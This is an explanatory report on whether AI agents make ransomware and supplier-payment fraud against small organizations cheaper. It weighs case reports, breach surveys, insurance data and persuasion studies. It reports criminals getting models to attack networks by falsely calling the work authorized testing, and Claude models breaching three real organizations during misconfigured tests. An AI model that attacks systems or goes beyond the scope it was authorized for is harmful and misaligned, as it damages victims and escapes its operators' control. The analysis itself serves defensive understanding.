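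In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos described such attacks as "noisy, but fast," because the agent keeps trying things and failing. He said round-the-clock monitoring is not enough unless somebody can also react immediately. Many of the small hospitals in Black Book's survey had neither this monitoring nor someone with the authority to shut a system down at night.

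The same attacker may be responsible for a second incident. *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked JadePuffer to an 18-hour intrusion. Someone used compromised accounts meant for software rather than people to delete most of the cloud storage accounts they targeted. A second company has now investigated activity linked to this attacker, but that does not confirm Sysdig's account of the first incident.

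### One message and 460 targets

A case published on July 30, 2026 comes closer to the cheap mass attack in Herley's formula. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined attacks by one Chinese-speaking operator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, the operator was based in Zhuhai, China, and attacked systems in Asia. The operator connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free program for running agents, and controlled it through the messaging app Telegram.

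According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator sent one instruction and then left the agent to work alone. The agent looked for systems exposed to the internet and decided which flaws to try, weighing how serious each one was against how many people used the product. Unit 42 says only that its researchers could not recover any operator input beyond the initial task, though the operator may have sent other messages that they did not find.

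The campaign targeted more than 460 systems, and many attempts failed because the systems' settings did not match what the attack required. Investigators confirmed only three breaches, according to the security company Aviatrix. That is a success rate of about 0.65%, so by Herley's formula a success would have to bring in roughly 150 times what a failure costs. A criminal would break even at about $300 per victim if each attempt cost $2, or about $3,000 if each cost $20. An agent that fails more than 99% of the time could therefore still be worth running against small firms, provided the criminal could collect the money without much extra work.

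The agent also exposed its own operator by starting a file server in its home directory, which let anyone who looked see the whole operation.

Another operator seems to have worked on a similar scale. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company Acronis into someone who connected more than ten AI models to tools for scanning and attacking systems. The activity involved emergency services and government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand, but this could mean anything from a scan to a break-in, so they may not all have been victims. The operator had set several tools to run without asking for approval, and reusable instructions carried details about targets from one campaign to the next. Criminals could use such records to learn which organizations are worth attacking, which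 Herley thought they would struggle to find out.

### Schools in Britain

In September 2026 an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware-as-a-service group, attacked a group of schools in Britain. The schools' network resembled the neglected systems Murphy and Stone worried about. A list of 47 machines included about 21 servers, one running a 2012 edition of Windows, and ten workstations on Windows 10, which had gone out of support in October 2025. ITPro reported these details in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*.

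The security company Bitdefender investigated but never found out how the attacker got in. The first recorded activity was on September 10, when the attacker took passwords from the backup system, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Over the next few days the attacker explored the network, created two administrator accounts with inconspicuous names (one was "library") and copied about 40 financial files.

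The schools kept several separate directories of user accounts, which should have limited the damage. On Saturday, September 19, when few school staff would have been at work, the attacker spent about three hours linking three of these directories so that a single account would work across all three. The attacker then reached 50 machines, tried to remove the security software and encrypted 37 machines.

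Bitdefender thinks a person chose the tasks and a language model carried out much of the repetitive work. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu bases this conclusion largely on the timing of the commands. On September 13, one command failed to do what the attacker wanted, and three more attempts followed at nearly equal intervals. The table compares these attempts with the corrections JadePuffer made after its failed login.

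| Attack | What changed from the previous attempt | Seconds since the previous attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3AM | Nothing | 41 |
| 3AM | One detail | 49 |
| 3AM | The whole command, rewritten for an older tool | 47 |
| JadePuffer | Two new approaches, tried at once | 12 |
| JadePuffer | A 15-line correction | 19 |

A person typing by hand should take longer to rewrite a command than to repeat it, but the 3AM attacker took between 40 and 101 seconds for each of nine retries, regardless of how much the command changed. The attacker took minutes to start a new task, which would fit a person reading the output and deciding what to do next.

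The timing is fairly strong evidence that nobody was composing the commands by hand. The attacker also left numbered revisions of the same script and tried to contact the backup software in a way that did not match its manual. Both suggest a model, and the second is a typical mistake for a model writing from memory. None of these signs is conclusive, since nine retries are not many and an experienced criminal could have had alternative commands ready to paste.

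The evidence that an agent ran the commands itself is weaker. Someone who copied each result into a chatbot and pasted the answer back would also take about a minute, whether the answer was long or short. Baciu accepts this possibility because Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine. JadePuffer's much shorter intervals make copying and pasting a little more plausible in the 3AM case, though a slow model or connection could also explain the difference.

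Whether an AI model only writes commands or also runs them affects how many schools one criminal can attack, though it would not matter to a head teacher with 37 encrypted machines. A model that writes commands for a person to paste reduces the skill needed and saves some time, but the person still has to be there for every attempt. An agent that retries failed attempts on its own leaves the person free to start on another school.

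The attack did not need a leading model or any new technique. Bitdefender's researchers told Infosecurity Magazine that the attackers already had the skill and money to do everything the model did. An alert for new links between account directories could have revealed the attack. Baciu points out that administrators rarely create such links, so the alert would take little effort to run. But a school would need someone to set it up and someone else to see it on a Saturday.

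### How other gangs divide the work

Sophos found a similar division of labor in a ransomware gang called Aur0ra. People broke into the networks. AI agents then mapped the networks, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little human input. Finally, people released the ransomware. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that the agents gained high-level administrative access in some networks, and that the gang later named three of those victims on its website.

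Aur0ra's members told the models that the work was authorized testing, the same lie Anthropic had described a year earlier. They used models from several companies, including Anthropic, so the lie evidently still worked at least some of the time. It is hard for a model to detect because real security testers give agents very similar instructions.

Northwave, a company that responds to ransomware attacks, also found evidence that a Claude agent had carried out a significant part of one attack under a criminal's control. Besides speeding up the usual steps, the agent helped the attacker try several routes into the victim's applications, which made the attack more like a thorough security test than ordinary ransomware. Such attacks could put a small organization at risk if it has fixed its most obvious weakness and is counting on intruders not looking for others.

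### Breaches during safety tests

An organization can also be breached when no criminal is involved. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro credits the discovery to Anthropic, which suggests that the victims either hadn't noticed or hadn't worked out who was responsible, though one of them may have noticed and kept quiet. A victim that does notice can't tell a misdirected test from a criminal attack and has to pay for much the same investigation. After Anthropic's disclosure, these organizations could at least approach a known developer about the cost.

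### Can the reports be trusted?

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and discovering the first attack of its kind is good advertising. When The Decoder covered JadePuffer, neither the victim, the police nor any other security company had confirmed Sysdig's account. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Its report on the 17 organizations was embarrassing because a criminal had used its product for extortion, but the report also presented the company as vigilant and the product as powerful. Most victims remain anonymous, so outsiders can't ask them what happened.

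Reports on the same attack may also be less independent than they look. Two other companies, Gambit Security and CloudSEK, published their own analyses of Aur0ra, but Help Net Security says both apparently relied on the same exposed folder of files. Their agreement makes a careless misreading of those files less likely, but it doesn't reveal anything the files left out.

Recovered code, instructions and timestamps are more trustworthy than labels such as "first" and "autonomous", because other specialists can check a sequence of commands if a company publishes it in detail. The labels are interpretations, and Sysdig had to qualify its own almost immediately. The reports are fairly good evidence that agents have searched networks, collected passwords and corrected their own mistakes during real attacks, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

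The known cases may also make criminals who use agents look clumsier than they are. Unit 42 saw an unusual amount of detail because the agent published its operator's files by mistake, and investigators could study Aur0ra because of the exposed folder. Anthropic could see what its own customer was doing. A careful criminal who ran a downloaded model on a private machine would leave investigators much less evidence.

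### How many of the victims were small?

The 3AM attack is the only one of these cases that clearly hit local institutions of modest size, and even those schools had about 21 servers between them. Anthropic gives the sectors of the 17 victim organizations it reported, but not their sizes. Many religious institutions and emergency services are small, but the victims also included a financial institution and the defense contractor. Sysdig did not name JadePuffer's victim, but the organization had more than 1,300 software settings and several customer databases, so it was probably running a fairly large online service, or at least had much more to attack than a shop with two laptops.

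None of the victims is known to have been as small as the clinic. This is weak evidence that agents have not attacked such places, because an attack usually becomes a published case only if somebody keeps records of it and a specialist examines them. The clinic's technician would probably wipe the machines and try to restore the billing system, and nobody would find out whether a person or an agent had run the commands.

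## Are small organizations attacked more often, or hurt more by each attack?

If the clinic wiped its machines and told nobody, the attack would also be missing from the figures people use to compare small organizations with large ones. Even complete figures would be confusing, because "attacked more" has several meanings. An attempt may be just a fraudulent email that nobody opens. A breach is an attempt that succeeds. Whether the organization survives a breach depends on how the loss compares with its revenue or budget. A small organization can face fewer attempts, suffer fewer breaches and lose less money in each one, and still be more likely to close.

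The two firms in this table are invented, but their losses roughly follow the American insurance figures discussed below.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $500 million |
| Largest loss it can absorb | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a breach in a year | 5% | 20% |
| Loss in nine breaches out of ten | $40,000 | $300,000 |
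| Loss in the tenth | $150,000 | $5 million |
| Chance of ruin in a year | 0.5% | 0% |

The large firm is four times as likely to have a breach and loses about $154,000 in an average year, compared with $2,550 for the small firm. Each can absorb a loss of 2% of its revenue, but the worst breach costs the large firm 1% and the small firm 3%. The small firm has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and 10% of its breaches are the worst kind, so its risk of ruin is 0.5% a year, or about 5% over ten years. If agents doubled the number of breaches at both firms, the small firm's risk of ruin would double, while the large firm would lose more money but survive.

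### Larger firms report more breaches

In Britain, larger businesses are more likely to report trouble. The table gives DSIT's percentages for the twelve months before each interview.

| Reported in the past year | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 42 | 46 | 65 | 69 |
| Any cyber crime | 17 | 24 | 41 | 48 |

The top row includes many attempts that went no further, because a business counts if its staff received a phishing email. Cyber crime is a narrower legal category, but phishing dominates it too. Ransomware had targeted devices at 7% of large businesses, 3% of medium ones and 1% of micro ones, down from 3% of micro businesses two years earlier.

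Of the businesses that noticed a breach or attack, 19% suffered a concrete result such as stolen money, lost access to files or a disrupted website, and DSIT found no difference by size. If the 19% applies to every size group, about 8% of micro businesses and 13% of large ones were harmed during the year.

Large businesses would report more incidents than small ones even if each of their employees were no more exposed. If every employee has a 5% chance of noticing a fraudulent email in a given year, a firm of five people has a 23% chance of noticing at least one, and a firm of 100 is almost certain to.

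### How much do small firms miss?

Small firms probably also miss more attacks. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* says that organizations can report only the breaches they have detected, so the survey may underestimate the total. This creates detection bias, where a group with weaker monitoring reports fewer breaches than another group that suffered just as many. One large business told DSIT's interviewers that it blocked more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. The clinic may also receive many, but nobody there counts them.

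Differences between industries also fit this explanation. In information and communication, 63% of businesses reported a breach or attack, about twice the 31% in retail and wholesale. Criminals may prefer to target technology firms, but these firms also employ people who can recognize an attack.

If micro businesses were affected as often as large ones, and large businesses missed nothing, then about four in ten affected micro businesses noticed nothing all year. That is easy to believe when many of the incidents are stray emails. For cyber crime, the same assumptions imply that nearly two in three affected micro businesses noticed nothing, which is harder to believe. A firm hit by successful ransomware knows about it because the attackers leave a note, though a firm without good security software might never learn of an attack that failed. Detection bias probably explains some of the difference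 between small and large firms, but nobody has measured how much.

### Where does "four times more likely" come from?

Small and medium-sized firms are now four times more likely to be attacked than larger ones, Cynthia Kaiser said in a keynote speech at the Infosecurity Europe conference. Kaiser is a former FBI official who works for Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection. Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026) reports her claim but gives no source for the figure.

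The claim that small organizations are attacked more often probably goes back to Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Small- and Medium-Sized Business Snapshot*. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects breach records each year from dozens of security companies, insurers and police forces. It counted 2,842 breaches at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 751 at larger ones, and its analysts wrote that there were "almost four times the number" of small victims as large ones. They added that this was partly because there are more small businesses, and perhaps also because of who had supplied the data.

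A count of victims measures risk only when it is divided by the number of organizations. In Britain about 97% of businesses have fewer than 50 employees. Suppose the same proportion held wherever Verizon's records came from. Even if the other 3% all had more than 1,000 employees, large organizations would be more than eight times as likely as small ones to appear in the 2025 data. If the slogan is based on these figures, they suggest the opposite of what people use them to claim.

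In the next edition, the ratio rose from about four to fifteen. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) covers records from late 2024 to November 2025, and the full report lists 7,153 breaches at small organizations and 466 at large ones. A change in who supplied the records is a more likely explanation, since the relative danger to small firms surely did not quadruple in a year. Verizon also didn't know the victim's size in 15,006 of the 22,625 breaches. In public administration, which includes town halls, the size was missing in 93% of cases.

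The same caution applies to Verizon's finding that about 96% of ransomware victims of known size were small or medium-sized. Verizon's 2025 snapshot found that ransomware was involved in 88% of breaches at small organizations and 39% at large ones. These are shares of recorded breaches, and large organizations record many kinds that small ones don't, which lowers ransomware's share of their total. Employees' mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person, made up 18% of breaches at large organizations and 1% at small ones. A clinic that emails a record to the wrong patient may never log the mistake, but it will notice a ransomware attack.

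There is somewhat better evidence that an attack on a smaller organization is more likely to succeed. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 34% of organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped ransomware attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Sophos sells security products, and the smaller organizations in its comparison are much bigger than the clinic. The gap is also fairly modest, and fewer than half of the larger organizations stopped attacks in time.

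### What does a breach cost?

Insurance claims are the clearest evidence of serious losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* draws on almost 70,000 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. The median loss was about $38,000 for firms with revenue below $25 million, $96,000 for those with revenue between $25 million and $250 million, and $283,000 for larger firms.

These losses grow much more slowly than revenue. Even the smallest firm in the top group has ten times the revenue of the largest firm in the bottom group, but the top group's median loss is only about seven times as high. One small-firm claim in ten cost around 3% of annual revenue or more, and one in forty cost over 7%. For medium and large firms, the costliest one in forty claims started at 2% of revenue or less. A firm with KNP's profit margin of about 1% would need about seven years of profits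 to cover a loss of 7% of revenue.

Some costs vary little with an organization's size, which probably explains part of this. Investigators have to establish how the intruder got in and what they took, whether the client has twenty machines or two hundred. Response and recovery accounted for 40% of known losses at small firms. The median bill for incident response across all the claims was about $25,000, but some bills were as low as $82, which Verizon's analysts suspect paid for informal help.

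DSIT's figures are much lower. Among businesses whose breach had a concrete result, the median cost was £560 for micro and small firms and £570 for medium and large ones. The most expensive tenth of cases cost at least £10,000 for the smaller firms and at least £83,600 for the larger ones, although the £83,600 figure comes from only 47 businesses.

The difference arises mainly because Verizon's analysts left out claims on which the insurer neither paid nor expected to pay anything. In most of these, the loss was below the deductible, the amount a customer must pay before the insurance does. The insurance study therefore describes bad breaches rather than the ordinary ones in the British survey. Leaving out low-cost incidents probably also exaggerates the difference between small and large firms, because large firms tend to have higher deductibles. About 78% of claims from small firms had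 a recorded loss, compared with 55% of all claims.

Both sources are likely to understate the worst losses. Insurance policies have limits and don't cover everything, and a firm that closed after a breach can't answer a later survey. The insurance figures also exclude firms with no policy, which include most micro businesses in Britain. Those firms would have to pay the whole loss themselves.

There is less evidence on public bodies. Ransomware accounted for 64% of insurance claims from public administration, compared with 39% of those from small firms. Sophos reports that 72% of local and state governments paid the ransom, the highest share of any sector. A town rarely goes out of business, but a town that pays a ransom has to take the money from other services or from taxpayers.

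### When being small protects

Being small has advantages. A firm of ten people may have no server of its own and share a good cloud provider's defenses. It also has fewer employees to deceive and fewer old accounts to steal. Its staff may find it easier to check an odd request supposedly from the boss if the boss sits across the room.

A small firm also offers criminals less money. The median opening demand from ransomware gangs was about 1.3% of the victim's revenue, according to earlier research cited by Verizon, so a small firm brings in a small ransom. Larger targets can justify more preparation. One large travel business told DSIT's interviewers that criminals had researched an employee for 12 months before making a fraudulent call, and nearly stole £500,000. No criminal would spend a year researching a small clinic. An agent might do such research cheaply, but a small firm would still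 have fewer systems for it to break into.

A small organization can still have a lot to steal, because a few employees can hold an enormous amount of data. National Public Data, an American company with a handful of employees, gathered personal information for background checks. Verizon reports that criminals stole 2.9 billion records from it in 2024 and put them up for sale. Most of the harm in such a case falls on the people in the records, so it doesn't appear in the company's losses.

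An organization with few systems has few substitutes when one fails. A large firm that loses one office can often move the work to another, but a clinic with one billing system and one appointment book has no second one to switch to.

### Who was hit in October 2026?

The British survey, the insurance claims and Verizon's breach counts all stop in 2025, before any model had completed AISI's simulated company network. The most recent evidence is a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance companies, published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most of the companies reported a dramatic rise in breaches in October 2026, with many putting it between 30% and 100%. The table lists some of their answers.

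| Company | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025, severe ones level |
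| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Level with October 2025, billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Level with October 2025 |

These answers can't be averaged, because the companies counted different things and used different baselines. A company that signed up many new customers during the year would also see more incidents, even if the danger to each customer stayed the same. Still, customer growth alone can't easily explain so many large increases in one month.

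Reuters did not break the results down by victim size. Booz Allen works largely for governments and big companies, and Sygnia and Kroll also handle many large corporate cases. Huntress mainly serves small and medium-sized businesses, often through managed service providers, and Sophos has many such customers. Both companies' counts stayed level, so the surge may have fallen mostly on larger organizations. But Arctic Wolf and eSentire, which have many mid-sized customers, both reported rises of around two-thirds.

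Even Huntress's smallest customers are better protected than the clinic, because someone watches their machines. These counts include only organizations that already pay a security company or can hire one after a breach. The surge could have reached thousands of others without changing the survey's results.

Rapid7's answer may be the most relevant to small organizations. Christiaan Beek, a Rapid7 vice-president, said that lower-level intrusions were rising sharply while severe ones stayed level, and he was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. His caution seems reasonable for Rapid7's customers. But whether an intrusion becomes severe depends partly on how soon someone stops it, and at the clinic that could take days.

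### Did AI play a part in 84% of ransomware attacks?

The security company Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries and eight sectors. Of those whose organizations had suffered ransomware attacks, 84% reported that the attackers had used AI. The CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) presents this share of victims as a share of attacks. The true share of attacks could be much lower, because 69% of the victims had suffered several successful attacks in a year, and a firm attacked five times could report AI use even if only one of those attacks involved it.

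It is also unclear how the respondents knew that attackers had used AI. Few victims have evidence as detailed as the command timings from the attack on the British schools, and even those timings did not settle whether an agent had run the commands. Many respondents may have inferred it from a well-written email or from what their security supplier told them. CBS News does not give the wording of the question, and "using AI" could mean anything from correcting the grammar of a ransom note to running the whole attack.

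Semperis sells protection for login and account systems, and 87% of the victims in its survey reported attacks on those systems. The company benefits from alarming answers, though that doesn't make them false. The CBS article doesn't give the size of the respondents' organizations, but most micro businesses have no IT or security professional to survey. The 84% figure is decent evidence that IT staff believe attackers now commonly use AI, but it doesn't measure how often agents attack small organizations.

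### What data would settle the matter?

Insurers hold some of the data needed to answer this question. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. Unlike Verizon's breach counts, this frequency measure has a denominator. If several insurers published both measures by revenue and by month, adjusted for deductibles, readers could see whether small customers were catching up with large ones on either measure, though the data would still exclude uninsured organizations.

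Researchers could remove detection bias by installing the same monitoring software at a random sample of clinics, town halls, small firms and large companies, and counting attempts and breaches the same way at each. If they followed the sample for several years and matched it with insolvency records, they would also capture the firms that close. To estimate how often an AI agent was involved, they would need to keep the attackers' commands, as Sysdig and Bitdefender did.

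If cheap agents are removing the protection that Herley described, breaches should rise faster at small organizations than at large ones, especially in the months after a capable open-weight model appears. The next editions of the British survey, which will cover 2026 and later, could provide an early sign. A narrowing gap in reported breaches between micro and large businesses would fit the theory, but better monitoring at micro businesses could also narrow it, and only the matched sample could distinguish between the two explanations.

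## How do AI agents change fraud against small organizations?

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. Criminals sometimes break into a real email account first, though a convincing imitation may be enough. Monitoring software can miss the fraud when there is no break-in, because the payment is made by an employee who is authorized to make it.

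### Peterborough pays the wrong account

Peterborough, New Hampshire, lost $2.3 million this way in 2021. The town had 6,284 residents, according to Government Technology's *New Hampshire Town Scammed Out of $2.3M by Cyber Criminals*, so the loss was about $366 per resident. SecureWorld (2021) put the loss at 15% of the town's annual budget.

The fraudsters got the town to change the bank details for one payment to the ConVal School District and two to a contractor working on a bridge, the Concord Monitor (2021) reported. They had begun sending emails in the spring, posing as other organizations, and nobody at Town Hall noticed the misspellings and discrepancies, according to another Concord Monitor article.

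On July 26 the town learned that the school district had not received its monthly $1.2 million payment. Finance staff tried to stop the payment, but the money had already left the town's account, according to a press release printed in the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript (2021). The fraudsters received money in both July and August, so at least one of the payments meant for the contractor seems to have gone to them after the town discovered the first theft.

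The thieves converted the money to cryptocurrency. The Secret Service and two banks recovered $594,000, about a quarter of it. New Hampshire Public Radio (2021) reported that most of the finance staff went on paid leave during the investigation, although officials did not believe the targeted employees were involved. Peterborough could absorb the loss, partly through luck. Its unrestricted reserves fell by only $111,179 over the year because of unexpected revenue and savings on a fiber project, according to the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript.

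The Peterborough theft happened more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so people presumably wrote the emails. But an AI agent would be well suited to exploiting the town's weaknesses. Officials said the criminals "took advantage of the transparent nature of public sector work" to find the largest payments, according to CBS News' *Cybercriminals Steal $2.3 Million From Peterborough, NH*. Towns publish contracts, budgets and staff names so that residents can see how officials spend public money, while a private firm can usually keep its list of suppliers confidential.

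Other weaknesses are common to most small organizations. At a large company, one employee typically approves an invoice, another changes a supplier's bank details and a third releases the payment. The clinic's manager does all three, so a criminal has only one person to deceive. She also knows most of her suppliers personally. She may notice that a message doesn't sound like the man who repairs the X-ray machine, but she may also be reluctant to ask an old acquaintance to prove who he is.

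### Which stages do agents make cheaper?

A supplier-payment fraud has roughly five stages, and agents help much more with the first three than with the last two.

| Stage | Effect of agents on cost | What still needs people or accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Research on suppliers, payments and staff | Much cheaper | Very little |
| Impersonation of a supplier or colleague | Cheaper | A believable email account or phone line |
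| Conversation with the employee | Much cheaper | Perhaps a person to handle surprises |
| Transfer | Little changed | An employee who pays and a bank that accepts the payment |
| Laundering | Little changed so far | Account holders who receive the money and pass it on |

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested the use of AI to research targets and make first contact. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, by offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. For two of four randomly assigned groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email to match. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

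| Email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

The AI emails did no better than the experts' email, but they were far cheaper. Researching a person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while using the tool cost about four cents. Emailing one person at each of 10,000 small firms would therefore take nearly three years of full-time work by hand, or cost about $400 with the tool.

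Each group in the experiment had only about 25 people, so any of the percentages could easily be off by 20 points. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email about research jobs, which suited a university audience and would probably do worse with a more varied one. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal, so the later date does not make them evidence about newer models.

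A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) started with only the email addresses of about 7,700 people and used them to search for personal information. The participants worked at a German university, TU Braunschweig, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). Personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each, Phishing Tackle reports. Universities and towns publish a lot about their staff, but an agent might find much less about the employees of a plumbing firm.

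Herley's formula implies that emails this cheap could make small organizations worth targeting, and *Before the AI Cybercrime Wave*, an advocacy article CivAI wrote with the Global Cyber Alliance, argues the same. But these experiments counted clicks, and a criminal who wants a supplier's payment usually has to keep a conversation going until somebody sends the money. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also points out that cheap messages aren't always convincing. It compared messages with four levels of workplace detail, though participants only said what they would do.

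### Can an agent keep up the conversation?

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams, which depend on long conversations. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted victims and won their trust. The other 13% took over when it was time to extract the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed the rest.

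The researchers then had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. The difference is about six people, so the percentages are rough.

Supplier fraud may take only a few businesslike messages and, unlike romance fraud, doesn't require the employee to form an emotional attachment. But if supplier fraud gangs divide their labor the way romance fraud gangs do, they could replace most of their staff with agents and would still need the people who handle the money.

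There is stronger evidence that AI can get people to give money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 2,888 people chat by text and then decide how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Some chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Others chatted with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group discussed something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

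This result does not show that an agent would be three times as good at fraud. Nobody impersonated anyone, and the charity was real. Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is also very different from sending $1.2 million of a town's money to a new bank account. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and had no employer's rules to follow. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on what they gave. That may matter less to a fraudster, who may need only one payment, than to a charity seeking regular donors.

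The model's persuasive advantage may also largely disappear when it has to pose as somebody else. In related experiments on political opinions, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. An agent posing as a bridge contractor would look odd if it sent long replies instantly, so it would have to accept similar limits. It would then be about as persuasive as a skilled person. That could still be very profitable, because the criminal would no longer have to pay that person.

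AI's effect on people's attitudes may not predict its effect on their behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no evidence of a correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behavior. Supplier fraud may need little persuasion anyway. Peterborough already intended to pay the school district, so the fraudsters only had to change where the money went.

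### The money still needs somewhere to go

Herley argued that thieves run short of money mules long before they run short of stolen passwords. Thieves who commit supplier fraud have much the same problem. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center, complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency made up less than 3% of the losses from business email compromise, which suggests that most of the money goes to a bank account first.

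One of those bank accounts was used in two cases. In March 2025 an older home buyer in Missouri received an email, seemingly from the company handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI got the receiving bank to freeze the money and found that the account's owner was the victim of a separate scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

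The Oregon city was lucky that the criminals reused an account the FBI had already found. They may not have known it was frozen, or they may have had few other accounts that could receive $6 million without attracting attention. Agents could get criminals more accounts by deceiving account holders, much as they deceive other victims. But each account still has to pass a bank's checks, and the bank can freeze it after one complaint.

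### How much of this fraud uses AI?

Reported losses from business email compromise reached $3.05 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud in the FBI's figures.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

In 2025 the number of complaints rose by about 16% while the average loss fell by 5%. Cheaper fraud that reaches smaller victims would produce this pattern, but so would better reporting of small losses. The average had also fallen the year before, when the number of complaints hardly changed. The FBI's main figures include individuals, such as the home buyer in Missouri, and don't break down losses by victim size. So they can't show whether small organizations lose more than large ones, either in total or relative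 to what they can afford.

The figures are also a poor measure of AI's role. The FBI linked only 135 of the 24,768 complaints to AI, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the total. This is almost certainly too low, because a bookkeeper who receives a fluent email that appears to come from a supplier can't tell whether AI wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realize how much AI was involved. CivAI cites a much higher estimate from KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, that AI helped write 82.6% of phishing emails detected between September 2024 and February 2025. But most phishing emails are not attempts to redirect a supplier's payment, and as in the Semperis survey, AI use may mean only help with the wording. The share of supplier fraud that agents carry out is unknown.

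### Who bears the loss?

A victim's first hope is to recover the money before the thieves move it. In 2025 the FBI tried 3,900 times to freeze money stolen through several kinds of fraud, and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. These cases include only payments reported in enough detail for the FBI to act, so 58% is not the average victim's chance of recovery. Peterborough, which learned of the theft only when the school district's payment did not arrive, recovered 26% of the stolen money.

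If stolen money can't be recovered, an American organization usually bears the loss itself. Federal rules on unauthorized electronic transfers protect consumers but not business accounts. Commercial transfers mostly come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in some form. If an intruder sends a payment from a firm's account, the bank may have to refund it unless the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the firm had agreed to. In supplier fraud, however, the firm's own employee authorizes the payment, and the bank has generally followed its customer's instructions.

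The receiving bank is also partly protected, because it can generally rely on the account number even if the name on the payment is someone else's, unless it actually knows the two don't match. The victim may still owe the real supplier. Some courts have shifted part of the loss to a supplier whose carelessness with its own email made the fraud possible, but the victim needs a lawyer to make that argument.

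Britain treats its smallest organizations more like consumers. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a payment between British accounts. The rule covers consumers, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The regulator capped the required reimbursement at £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent.

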